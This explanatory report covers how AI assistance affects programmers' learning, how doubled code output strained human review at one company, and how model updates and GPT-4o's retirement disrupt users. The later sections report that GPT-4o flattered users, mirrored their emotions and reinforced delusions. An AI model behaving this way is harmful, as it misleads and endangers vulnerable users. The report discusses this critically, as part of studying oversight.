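The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. All participants had instructions, examples and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution if they asked.

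Both groups had instructions to work as fast as they could. Anthropic writes in its summary of the trial that participants knew a quiz would follow. The 14-question quiz, which they took without AI, covered how Trio works, what a piece of code does and why another piece fails.

According to Anthropic, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 out of 27 points, or about 15 percentage points, but also gives it as 17%. The gap is large either way, at roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, and would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). It was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the kind of knowledge most relevant to supervising an agent, but this breakdown was exploratory.

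In return, the assistant saved only about two minutes, roughly 23 instead of 25, and that difference could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Some participants lost up to 11 minutes writing their questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it had to deal with more errors. Its members typically ran into three, compared with one in the AI group. Some were typing mistakes, but others forced them to understand Trio. For instance, programmers who start an operation without telling the program to wait for it get a warning. To clear the warning, they have to learn why the program needs to wait. The quiz tested this sort of knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly, because it randomly assigned access to AI, not the number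 of errors people had to solve.

Not everyone with AI learned little. From recordings of people's screens, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
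| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm that code was right | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who had the assistant write the code and then asked about it scored more than twice as high as people who only had it write the code, even though the two groups worked in almost the same way. Asking a few follow-up questions may let anyone use AI without losing knowledge, but Anthropic states that this part of the analysis does not establish a causal link. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked how the code works may have been more curious or experienced and might also have scored well without AI. Some groups were as small as two people,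 so a single unusual person could also change the result.

Another result from the trial shows that such comparisons can be misleading. Within each group, people who spent more time actively coding scored lower. Shen and Tamkin explain that more experienced programmers needed less time and already had better background knowledge, so coding practice presumably didn't cause the lower scores.

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the group without AI. If the way they worked explains this, they avoided a loss but gained no extra knowledge from having an assistant. Among the others, people who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so retyping code didn't seem to make up for not trying to understand it.

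Studies outside the laboratory have the same difficulty showing cause and effect. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) sorted students' use of AI into five patterns. The patterns differed clearly in how many times students submitted code, but much less in task scores. A good score on work done with AI also doesn't show what a student could do alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift in how newer cohorts practice that is consistent with the use of AI. Its data don't show that AI caused the shift, and the paper relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for evidence of cause.

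That trial covered only one programming tool and about an hour of work, and the quiz came right after the tasks. People in either group might forget most of what they learned within a month, or fill the gaps once they needed the tool at work. Participants received a fixed payment and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. The trial also didn't test whether programmers lose skills they already have. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues feared this, describing their coding skills as "getting rusty".

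Participants in the trial used a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because users have to do even less. Writing a question sometimes made participants reread the instructions and think about what they needed to know, and an agent that does the whole task from one request would remove much of that. Their prediction is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

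### Programming skill and experience with agents

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated themselves as better Python programmers resolved more silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Participants who had more experience with agents did not do better, and those who often delegated work to AI did not check more thoroughly.

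This result limits what we can infer from Anthropic's usage records, which show that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners. They may have learned how the product behaves and when to step in, but that familiarity doesn't necessarily help someone think of testing two classes that meet at ten o'clock. With only 36 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience.

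Together with Shen and Tamkin's trial, the result suggests that heavy use of AI could gradually weaken people's ability to supervise it. Programmers who rely on AI while learning would know less about how their tools work and so would miss more defects in an agent's code. Bainbridge had much the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, so their trial is good evidence that access to AI reduced what participants learned in that hour. The link between programming skill and catching defects is only an association, because it comes from comparing people who already differed in skill. People who call themselves advanced may also be more careful, more motivated or better at reading instructions. Skill very likely makes some difference, but its effect could be much smaller than the gap between 17% and 57%.

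The two studies also tested different knowledge. Participants mainly had to understand what the program was for to find the missing refunds, while the quiz covered how Trio works. A programmer who learned little about Trio might still notice a wrong balance, and an accountant who can't program might notice it sooner than either group. Losing technical knowledge should matter most for errors that don't show in the result, such as an operation that usually finishes in time but sometimes doesn't.

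To test the whole argument, researchers could randomly assign people to learn a tool with or without AI, wait a few weeks, and then give everyone agent-written code with silent defects. They could do the same with office work by teaching new employees to prepare a quarterly report and later giving them one that counts a region twice. They could also assign some people to ask for explanations, to find out whether asking itself protects learning.

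In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked the assistant only about concepts took 22 minutes on average, two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything. An employer training new staff would probably think the extra time worthwhile, but people in a hurry may not take it. One participant in the AI group wrote, "I feel like I got lazy." Another wanted to understand Trio much better but felt there wasn't time.

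## A company that asked its developers to double output

In the experiments on silent defects, each person had one piece of an agent's work to check and nothing else waiting. At a workplace, the next piece may arrive before anyone has finished with the last. One software company's records show what can happen when the pace of work rises. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its developers by email to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI.

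The company measured productivity in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for review. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it, and someone then merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with usage logs from Claude Code and a similar tool, Cursor. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

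### Separating AI from everything else

The main comparisons cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. They averaged 21.2 pull requests a month from January to April 2025, before the email, and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Developers who were there the whole time increased their output slightly more, so the rise didn't come from hiring more productive people.

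That figure doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI, because other things also changed during the year. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after she started using AI with the change in comparable coworkers' output over the same months. Suppose her pull requests rise from 20 to 30 a month while theirs rise from 20 to 22. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36.

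With this approach, the researchers estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use AI immediately raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as people used it more. The gain from heavier use is less certain, since productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to do. When the researchers compared AI users only with people who had not started yet, the average effect shrank to between 14% and 18% and could have been due to chance. They argue that this stricter method understates an effect that grows over time.

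The developers don't seem to have inflated their output, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But AI tools may use more lines for the same job, and the researchers couldn't measure how useful the added code was. Longer hours explain at most about a fifth of the gain.

He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope", and in the latest version of the paper an "upper bound", because the company was unusually well placed to benefit. It was young, had many new projects, and did not cap spending on AI tools. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. In code projects started before 2022, AI use raised output by only about 12%, and that increase could be due to chance. A bank with twenty-year-old software should therefore expect a much smaller gain. The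 results aren't a strict limit, though, and later models might allow a larger gain.

### Who reviewed the additional code

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, because it also had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
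| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human effort increased, although these shares don't show it. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares apply to the whole volume, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

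Reviewers mostly coped by approving more pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number she approved silently roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a pull request carefully before approving it silently, so we can't tell how many of these approvals were a formality.

Review also took longer. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish at the 2025 peak. That figure then fell, mainly because the company sent fewer pull requests through full human review. For those that still got a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about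 63 before the rise.

Reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written code for less attention. Within the same month and the same developer's work, it was as likely as other code to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but theirs had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Volume and individual habits may therefore matter more than who or what wrote the code. Practices vary a lot, however, and *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests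 written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review.

### What a steady revert rate can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if the company had started merging large amounts of obviously broken code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

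They also describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%, which is not trivial.

Failures can increase even when the revert rate stays the same. If a company reverts 2 of 100 pull requests one month and 4 of 200 the next, the rate is 2% in both months, but customers may have encountered twice as many faults. At this company, reverts per developer rose about 40%, less than pull requests overall.

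The revert rate also covers only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo. A program that ignores refunds can run for months before an accountant complains, and a developer will then probably fix the calculation without reverting the original change. Security holes and hard-to-maintain code may take even longer to cause trouble, and the data end in April 2026. When fewer people read the code, such defects are more likely to go unnoticed, which by itself would keep the revert rate low.

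Bug fixes grew faster than any other kind of pull request, to about 2.6 times their earlier number per developer. AI may have helped people clear old bugs, or the new code may have contained more bugs. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell which.

### Why waiting grows faster than work

It may seem odd that reviews slowed down so much before the company changed its process. A simple model of a queue shows how this can happen. Suppose a team can review 10 pull requests a day. If *μ* is this capacity and *λ* is the number that arrive each day, the average time from submission to the end of the review, in days, is

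*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

With 4 arrivals a day, *W* is 1/6 of a day, or 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 8, it is half a day. Doubling the arrivals triples the average wait, even though the team could still handle two more reviews a day. At 9 arrivals the average is a full day, and at 10 or more the backlog keeps growing.

This happens because work arrives unevenly. A team with plenty of spare time catches up soon after a busy morning, but one that is nearly always busy still has the morning's pull requests waiting when the next rush comes.

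These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the company. The formula assumes that pull requests arrive at random around a steady average, that review times vary randomly (with many short reviews and a few long ones), and that the team works like a single reviewer who takes requests one at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a request and that review capacity doesn't change as the queue grows.

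The model can still show how close a company might be to trouble. Here, arrivals grew by a factor of 3.1 and capacity by a factor of 1.5. Suppose two teams could each review 10 pull requests a day before those changes, and can review 15 now. If the first team used to get 4 a day, it now gets 12.4, and the average time rises from 0.17 to 0.38 days. If the second used to get 5, it now gets 15.5 and can never catch up. Before the change, both teams were idle at least half the time, and a manager would hardly have noticed the difference between them.

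As the queue grows, real reviewers speed up by reading less closely or approving without comment. This increases capacity but makes reviews less thorough, and the length of the queue no longer shows that anything is wrong.

### Much more code and a few more releases

Faster coding helps a company only if it leads to software that people can use. He and colleagues had no release records, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) did. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, they followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, was associated with 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

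The contrast between 180% and 30% is probably somewhat exaggerated. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for unattended agents, because these agents can't release software directly. Without them, the increase in commits is 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. More code is of little use if nobody has time to review, test and release it. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. An elasticity below 1 means that the two inputs complement each other, so a lot more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard model of this kind, if a stage of the work accounts for a share *s* of the cost and AI makes its output unlimited, total output can grow at most by a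 factor of

(1 − *s*)^(−*σ* / (1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* is the elasticity and human effort in the other stages stays the same. If writing code is half the cost and *σ* is 0.25, the limit is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Even free and unlimited code would increase output by only about a quarter.

But the researchers estimated the elasticity from the same gap it is supposed to explain, so it doesn't prove that people are the bottleneck. Developers may also have used AI for experiments they never meant to release, or put more changes into each release. The data cover only public projects. The percentages are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase.

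The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months did not increase. Some of these apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Executives describe a similar gap outside software. In *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026), a workplace consultant says that individual employees report gains while their companies see hardly any results. This is only an impression, but it comes from people with an interest in finding results.

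### Busier days and tired supervisors

The queue model assumes that reviewers never get tired. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of UC Berkeley spent eight months studying a US technology company with 200 employees. Ye watched people at work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told interviewer Laura Counts that AI had intensified people's work in three ways. They took on tasks that used to belong to someone else, sent requests to AI during lunch or in the evening, and kept several jobs going at once, sometimes with multiple agents.

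Nobody had necessarily asked employees to put in extra effort. They enjoyed the momentum while working with AI, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Ye suspects that the extra effort gradually becomes the expected standard, which leads people to take on even more.

Months of observation can reveal habits that people wouldn't mention in a survey. But the study covered only one company, which gave its staff broad access to AI, and didn't compare it with a similar company that lacked AI. A growing business might have become busier anyway. The study also didn't measure whether tired employees made more mistakes.

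The company's records support part of Ye's account. The share of developers' activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%, and the number of weekend days they worked rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. These changes are small and probably overstate the extra hours, since each additional pull request leaves another timestamp.

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies about fatigue. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or supervising AI beyond one's capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and that people who used several tools or supervised several agents were most at risk. According to ITPro, the rate was 26% in marketing,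 18% in software development and about 9% among managers.

The survey linked the fatigue to errors and to plans to quit, but it can't show that supervising AI caused either. People in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired. The definition also names AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge why they were exhausted, which is hard. And "ever" includes people who felt this fatigue only once, so the 14% is a poor estimate of how many are regularly worn out.

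### Five ways to relieve reviewers

A company in this position can hire or train more reviewers, lower its targets, ask for smaller changes, automate reviews, or limit unfinished work. The table applies each remedy to the team that can review 10 pull requests a day and receives 8, where a pull request takes half a day on average to get through review.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Average time in review |
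|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Capacity rises to 12 a day | 0.25 days |
| Lower targets | Arrivals fall to 6 a day | 0.25 days |
| Smaller changes | Each pull request becomes two, which take half as long to review | 0.25 days per half |
| Automated review | Half the pull requests no longer need a person | 0.17 days for the others |
| Limit on unfinished work | Developers can't submit anything while four pull requests are open | 0.22 days |

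**More reviewers.** In this example, a fifth more review capacity would halve the time, so even a few more reviewers can help a team that is nearly always busy. The company increased its number of reviewers by half and still fell behind because volume tripled. Demirer recommends moving staff to the late stages of development, such as merging and releasing, but his study didn't test this. New reviewers also need to know the code well enough to find problems, and experienced developers are scarce.

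Lowering the output target now might not reduce the volume much, because the target seems to have worked mainly by getting people to start using AI. Apart from the effect of AI use, output rose by only about 10% across the company after the email. The employees Ye observed also took on more work without being told to. A company could instead change what it rewards. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many pull requests people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. This would at least stop managers from counting unreviewed code as progress.

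Pull requests at this company got larger, so the study can't show what smaller ones would have achieved. AI-written changes took longer to review even after adjusting for size, so splitting them would probably remove only some of the delay. A split change can also be harder to understand if a reviewer sees the two halves on different days. If a company counts pull requests, splitting them also makes developers look more productive than they are.

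**Automated review** has the most evidence of these remedies, because the company relied on it. Overall waiting times fell, and the revert rate didn't rise. But for the reasons above, many defects wouldn't show up in that rate, and a second model may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the code. Automated review may not save time either. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, 29% of respondents said reviews took longer with AI, and 24% reported saving time.

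**Limits on unfinished work.** In the example, about one pull request in eight would arrive when four were already open. If its author holds it back until there is room, the limit only changes where it waits. The limit helps if she reviews a colleague's work in the meantime, because this adds capacity when the team needs it most. Neither He and colleagues nor Ye and Ranganathan tested such a limit. Ye suggests collecting non-urgent AI output and handling it in batches, with protected time for concentrated work, but this too is advice and not a result.

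The company could use automated review and check what it misses by having people carefully review a random 5% of the pull requests that would otherwise merge without a human reader. At 300 such pull requests a month, that is 15 reviews. If reviewers find serious defects in three, the company has reason to think that about a fifth of its unread pull requests have similar problems, though with so few reviews the true share could easily be half or twice that. After a few months, it would know far more about its code's quality than it could learn from the revert rate.

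## Replacing a model that people have learned to work with

People who use a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong, and they check there most carefully. The manager may have found that her agent adds up spreadsheets reliably but misreads photographed receipts, so she checks only the receipts. A new model might read receipts well but count returned goods as sales. Even if it makes fewer mistakes overall, she will be checking the wrong part of the report.

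Bansal, Nushi, Horvitz and colleagues (2019) described this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* for systems that recommend a decision, which a person then accepts or replaces with her own. A user of such a system forms a mental model of it, a set of beliefs about when it is right or wrong. An update can make those beliefs false.

### One hundred cases before and after an update

Suppose a user and a model handle 100 cases. The old model is right on 80. The user knows which ones, accepts those answers, and does the other 20 correctly herself, so all 100 come out right. The new model is right on 90, but the 10 it gets wrong are among the 80 that the old model got right. If the user keeps her old habits, she accepts 10 wrong answers and ends up with 90 correct. She also still does 20 cases by hand, all of which the new model would have got right.

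The compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues introduced is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right) = 70 / 80 = 87.5%.

| How the user works | Correct with the old model | Correct with the new model | Cases she does herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 80 | 90 | 0 |
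| Does the 20 cases the old model gets wrong | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Has relearned, and does the 10 cases the new model gets wrong | – | 100 | 10 |

The update harms a user who had learned exactly when to check the model's work, although it helps someone who never checks. Once she has relearned when to check, she gets all 100 cases right again with half the manual work, provided she can do those 10 cases correctly. Judging by how many silent defects programmers missed, few real users know a model's errors this well. An update does less harm to someone who has only a vague idea of the model's weak points.

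When Bansal and colleagues examined three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. This is not surprising, because ordinary training tries to reduce the total number of errors and treats a new error like any other. They therefore proposed an extra penalty for new errors. In simplified form, the developer minimizes

*L* + *λD*,

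where *L* is the ordinary penalty for errors on all cases, *D* is the penalty for errors on the cases the old model got right, and *λ* sets how much those errors count in addition.

If we count errors, the new model in the example scores 10 + 10*λ*. Another candidate might be right on only 85 cases but include all of the old 80, so it would score 15. The developer would choose this second candidate whenever *λ* is above 0.5. It makes more errors, but a user with unchanged habits would still get all 100 cases right.

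### How often newer language models lose correct answers

Developers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips across updates of small open models. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each old version solved between 43 and 125, and its replacement failed 10 to 17 of those.

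Users can't avoid the problem by checking only difficult cases. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's uncertainty did not fully explain which answers would flip, and explained less as tasks got harder. They also looked for warning signs in the new model's output and in the differences between the two versions, but the most useful sign depended on the task and the update.

Commercial models show similar losses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares grades from successive model versions with those of human assessors. Each version received the same instructions and graded how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. Between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, accuracy rose from 47% to 54% on one set of passages and from 59% to 62% on another. Yet the newer model got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older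 one had got right. Those cases made up about 11% of the older model's correct grades, so compatibility was roughly 89%, close to the figure in the invented example.

The change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini was much worse. With the simpler of two prompts, accuracy fell from 56–60% to 36–39%. The paper describes the loss as 28.0% of the older model's correct grades, which is too small to lower accuracy by 20 percentage points. The figures fit if the loss was 28.0% of all cases, or nearly half of the older model's correct grades.

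With a different prompt, which made the model answer a list of questions about each passage, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than its predecessor. Part of the loss therefore came from instructions that no longer suited the model, and a user might recover some of it by rewriting them. These tests also count a grade of 2 instead of 3 as an error. When Yu and colleagues repeated some runs, overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual grades may still have varied by chance.

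A new model is especially likely to surprise people when the old one did something useful without being asked. For example, a manager who has always received a short summary at the top of her report may never have thought to ask for one. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that a prompt either stated or left out. It found that most updates caused little change or an improvement, but results got worse in 22.9% of cases, and large declines were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim.

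### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. According to Nairametrics (2026), chief executive Sam Altman also promised ample notice if OpenAI decided to retire the model later.

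*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 13% described GPT-4o as part of the writer's work, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. These groups overlapped in 6.3% of posts, leaving 99 posts only in the work group and 309 only in the attachment group.

Users who had lost a tool they worked with described a problem close to the one in Bansal's example. They had learned the model's quirks, developed prompts for it and built routines around its output. One person who used the model in a creative business wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Others had lost a companion, including one user who had named his assistant Rui and did not accept that Rui could exist on another model.

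These posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they don't show how common either complaint was among ChatGPT's users. People may also exaggerate in public, and the posts don't show whether GPT-5 was worse at the work in question. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to include demands for rights or a say in the decision (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had made the change, and a better model would not necessarily have prevented it.

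On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that some subscribers had needed more time in August 2025 to move work such as creative brainstorming, and that others preferred the model's warmth. It also said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had improved in both areas, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Those users had 15 days' notice, which seems short.

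People whose work is disrupted need different help from people who lose a companion. Someone who used GPT-4o to brainstorm can compare its suggestions with GPT-5's, change her prompts and probably recover most of what she lost. More time with both models would help her. It might also give a user who was attached to GPT-4o a chance to say goodbye, but learning to use GPT-5 won't bring back the same companion.

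The compatibility score is also of little use for assessing users' attachment to a model, because it assumes that everyone agrees on which answers are right. In a passage quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Yet some users considered its warm, agreeable replies its best quality. If a newer model is more reserved, the company may count as an improvement a change that these users dislike.

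### How long people have before the next change

Developers who build software on a model usually choose a version and keep it until its provider shuts it down. People using an app have less control. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, cited it in January as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, and removed it from ChatGPT on March 11, after about four months. Developers can use GPT-5.1 until April 2027.

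The table gives other examples from the two companies' announcements and retirement schedules. "API" is the service developers use to connect their software to a model. The starting months are based on the dates in the version names.

| Model and service | Available from | Shutdown | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 13, 2026 | 21 months | 15 days |
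| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) in the API | August 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 in the API | August 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 in the API | August 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the API | September 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |

Companies release new models much faster than they retire old ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which appears to be a year after its release. If so, Anthropic released five Opus models between February 5 and September 22, 2026, one every 57 days on average. Yu and colleagues note that Google released four versions of Gemini Flash within three and a half months.

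Whether this is too fast for a user depends on how long she takes to relearn and how serious her errors are. Suppose the user in the example needs 300 cases to learn where the new model fails, and the errors she misses fall steadily from 10 per 100 cases to none. She will miss 15 errors. If dealing with the consequences of each takes as long as doing 20 cases by hand, she loses the time it takes to do 300 cases. The new model then saves her the work of 10 cases in every 100, so she needs another 3,000 cases to make up the loss. At 50 cases per working day, that takes until about three months after the update.

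She would never break even if she moved to a new model every 57 days and each one brought similar errors, but if she moved once a year, she would gain from most of the year's work. A user who loses only two cases' worth of work to each error would recover her small loss within six working days of relearning, so frequent updates would suit her well. These numbers are invented, and no recent experiment seems to measure how quickly people relearn a language model's weak points.

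### Making an update easier to absorb

A longer notice period is most useful if people can run both models during it. In the example, the models disagree on 30 of the 100 cases, 20 that only the new model gets right and 10 that only the old one gets right. A user who checked those 30 would find all of the new model's errors before relying on it. OpenAI similarly advises developers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results. Comparing is harder when the output is an agent's report, because two drafts will differ in many harmless ways.

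OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models in the API, unless safety or compliance requires less. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its retirement schedule mentions no safety or compliance reason. OpenAI's developer forum includes a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice". Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. Either notice period might be enough for a programmer with a set of automatic tests, but a department that prepares one report a quarter could use the new model only once or twice before the old one is retired.

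Fixed versions let people choose when to switch, so they can avoid busy periods such as the week before a board meeting. Lai cites earlier research in which optional rollouts with clear settings helped people adapt because they kept some control. But a fixed version only postpones relearning, and the eventual change may be larger. For example, Anthropic recommends that users of Opus 4.5 move to Opus 5.5, skipping four versions. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, updates between generations often caused heavy losses, while the last small update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8, lost only about 5% of the correct grades. Returning to an old version can also be disruptive once people have adapted to the new one, because they lose the new version's improvements.

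Companies could write change notes for users as well as for programmers. If a company wrote that the new version reads receipts more accurately but often counts returns as sales, the manager would know to check returns, which they couldn't learn from a higher benchmark score. In 2019, Amershi and colleagues recommended notifying users about changes. A company can't know how a model will behave in every office, but it could at least publish the kinds of task that got worse. Yu and colleagues show that such a list is possible. They found that, with the simpler prompt, the most common problem in newer Gemini models was giving too much weight to one aspect of a passage. However, a Gemini model did most of the sorting of problems into types, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

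In a gradual rollout, a small share of users receives the new model first, so the company can stop if many of them run into trouble. The change is still just as abrupt for each person. But a gradual rollout could supply the missing evidence on relearning. If a company switched users in random order and planted a few known errors, it could compare how many errors people caught in the weeks before and after the switch.

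Compatibility testing is probably the most practical remedy for an employer, because all it needs from the AI company is access to both models. Suppose an office keeps 200 past tasks with known answers. The old model gets 160 right, and the new one fails 20 of those, so compatibility is 87.5%, give or take about five percentage points. The 20 failures are more useful than the score, because staff can see whether they are trivial and what they have in common. The office can then wait, rewrite its instructions or tell people what to check.

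Developers can also try to prevent regressions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several methods, including training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, and choosing between the old and new answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tested a version of the last method, in which software sends risky cases back to the old model. Their test was a proof of concept, and the method works only while someone keeps the old model running.

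### What it costs to keep an old model

Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces people who value a particular model to switch. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* adds that each extra model needs support, evaluation and monitoring, and makes the menu more cluttered. Keeping a model is easier to justify when a tenth of users depend on it than when a thousandth use it. But a thousandth of users can be 100,000 people, which is still a lot, and the share who choose a model each day doesn't show how many need it for an important task once a month.

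A more serious drawback of keeping an old model available is that people remain exposed to its faults. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o was unsafe because it tended to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions, and that the campaign to save it was a symptom of the problem. This is a strong reason to stop offering the model to people who might be harmed, but a weaker reason to withdraw it from a business that uses it to sort invoices. OpenAI kept the model in the API after removing it from ChatGPT. Sudden withdrawal also has risks for the people the argument is meant to protect. Willison mentions that someone who already relies on a model for advice about their life could experience its unannounced loss as a shock.

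Correcting the fault in the old model would not avoid this choice entirely. Further training could make GPT-4o less flattering, but it might also change how the model brainstorms or lays out a page, and people would again have to find out what was different. That disruption is reasonable if the fault is dangerous, but if the change is a small improvement in average accuracy, a company can more easily let people finish the quarter with the model they know.

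## Proposals to slow AI development and workplace deployment

When a company gives notice before retiring a model, its users get time to adjust, but the rest of the industry doesn't slow down. In the second half of 2026, AI researchers, executives and lawmakers proposed slowing the whole industry. Nearly all of them wanted to slow development, mainly because they feared security failures and losing control of the models. Separate rules cover workplace deployment. The European Union has set conditions for human oversight of some AI systems, and German law gives employees' representatives a say before an employer introduces AI tools.

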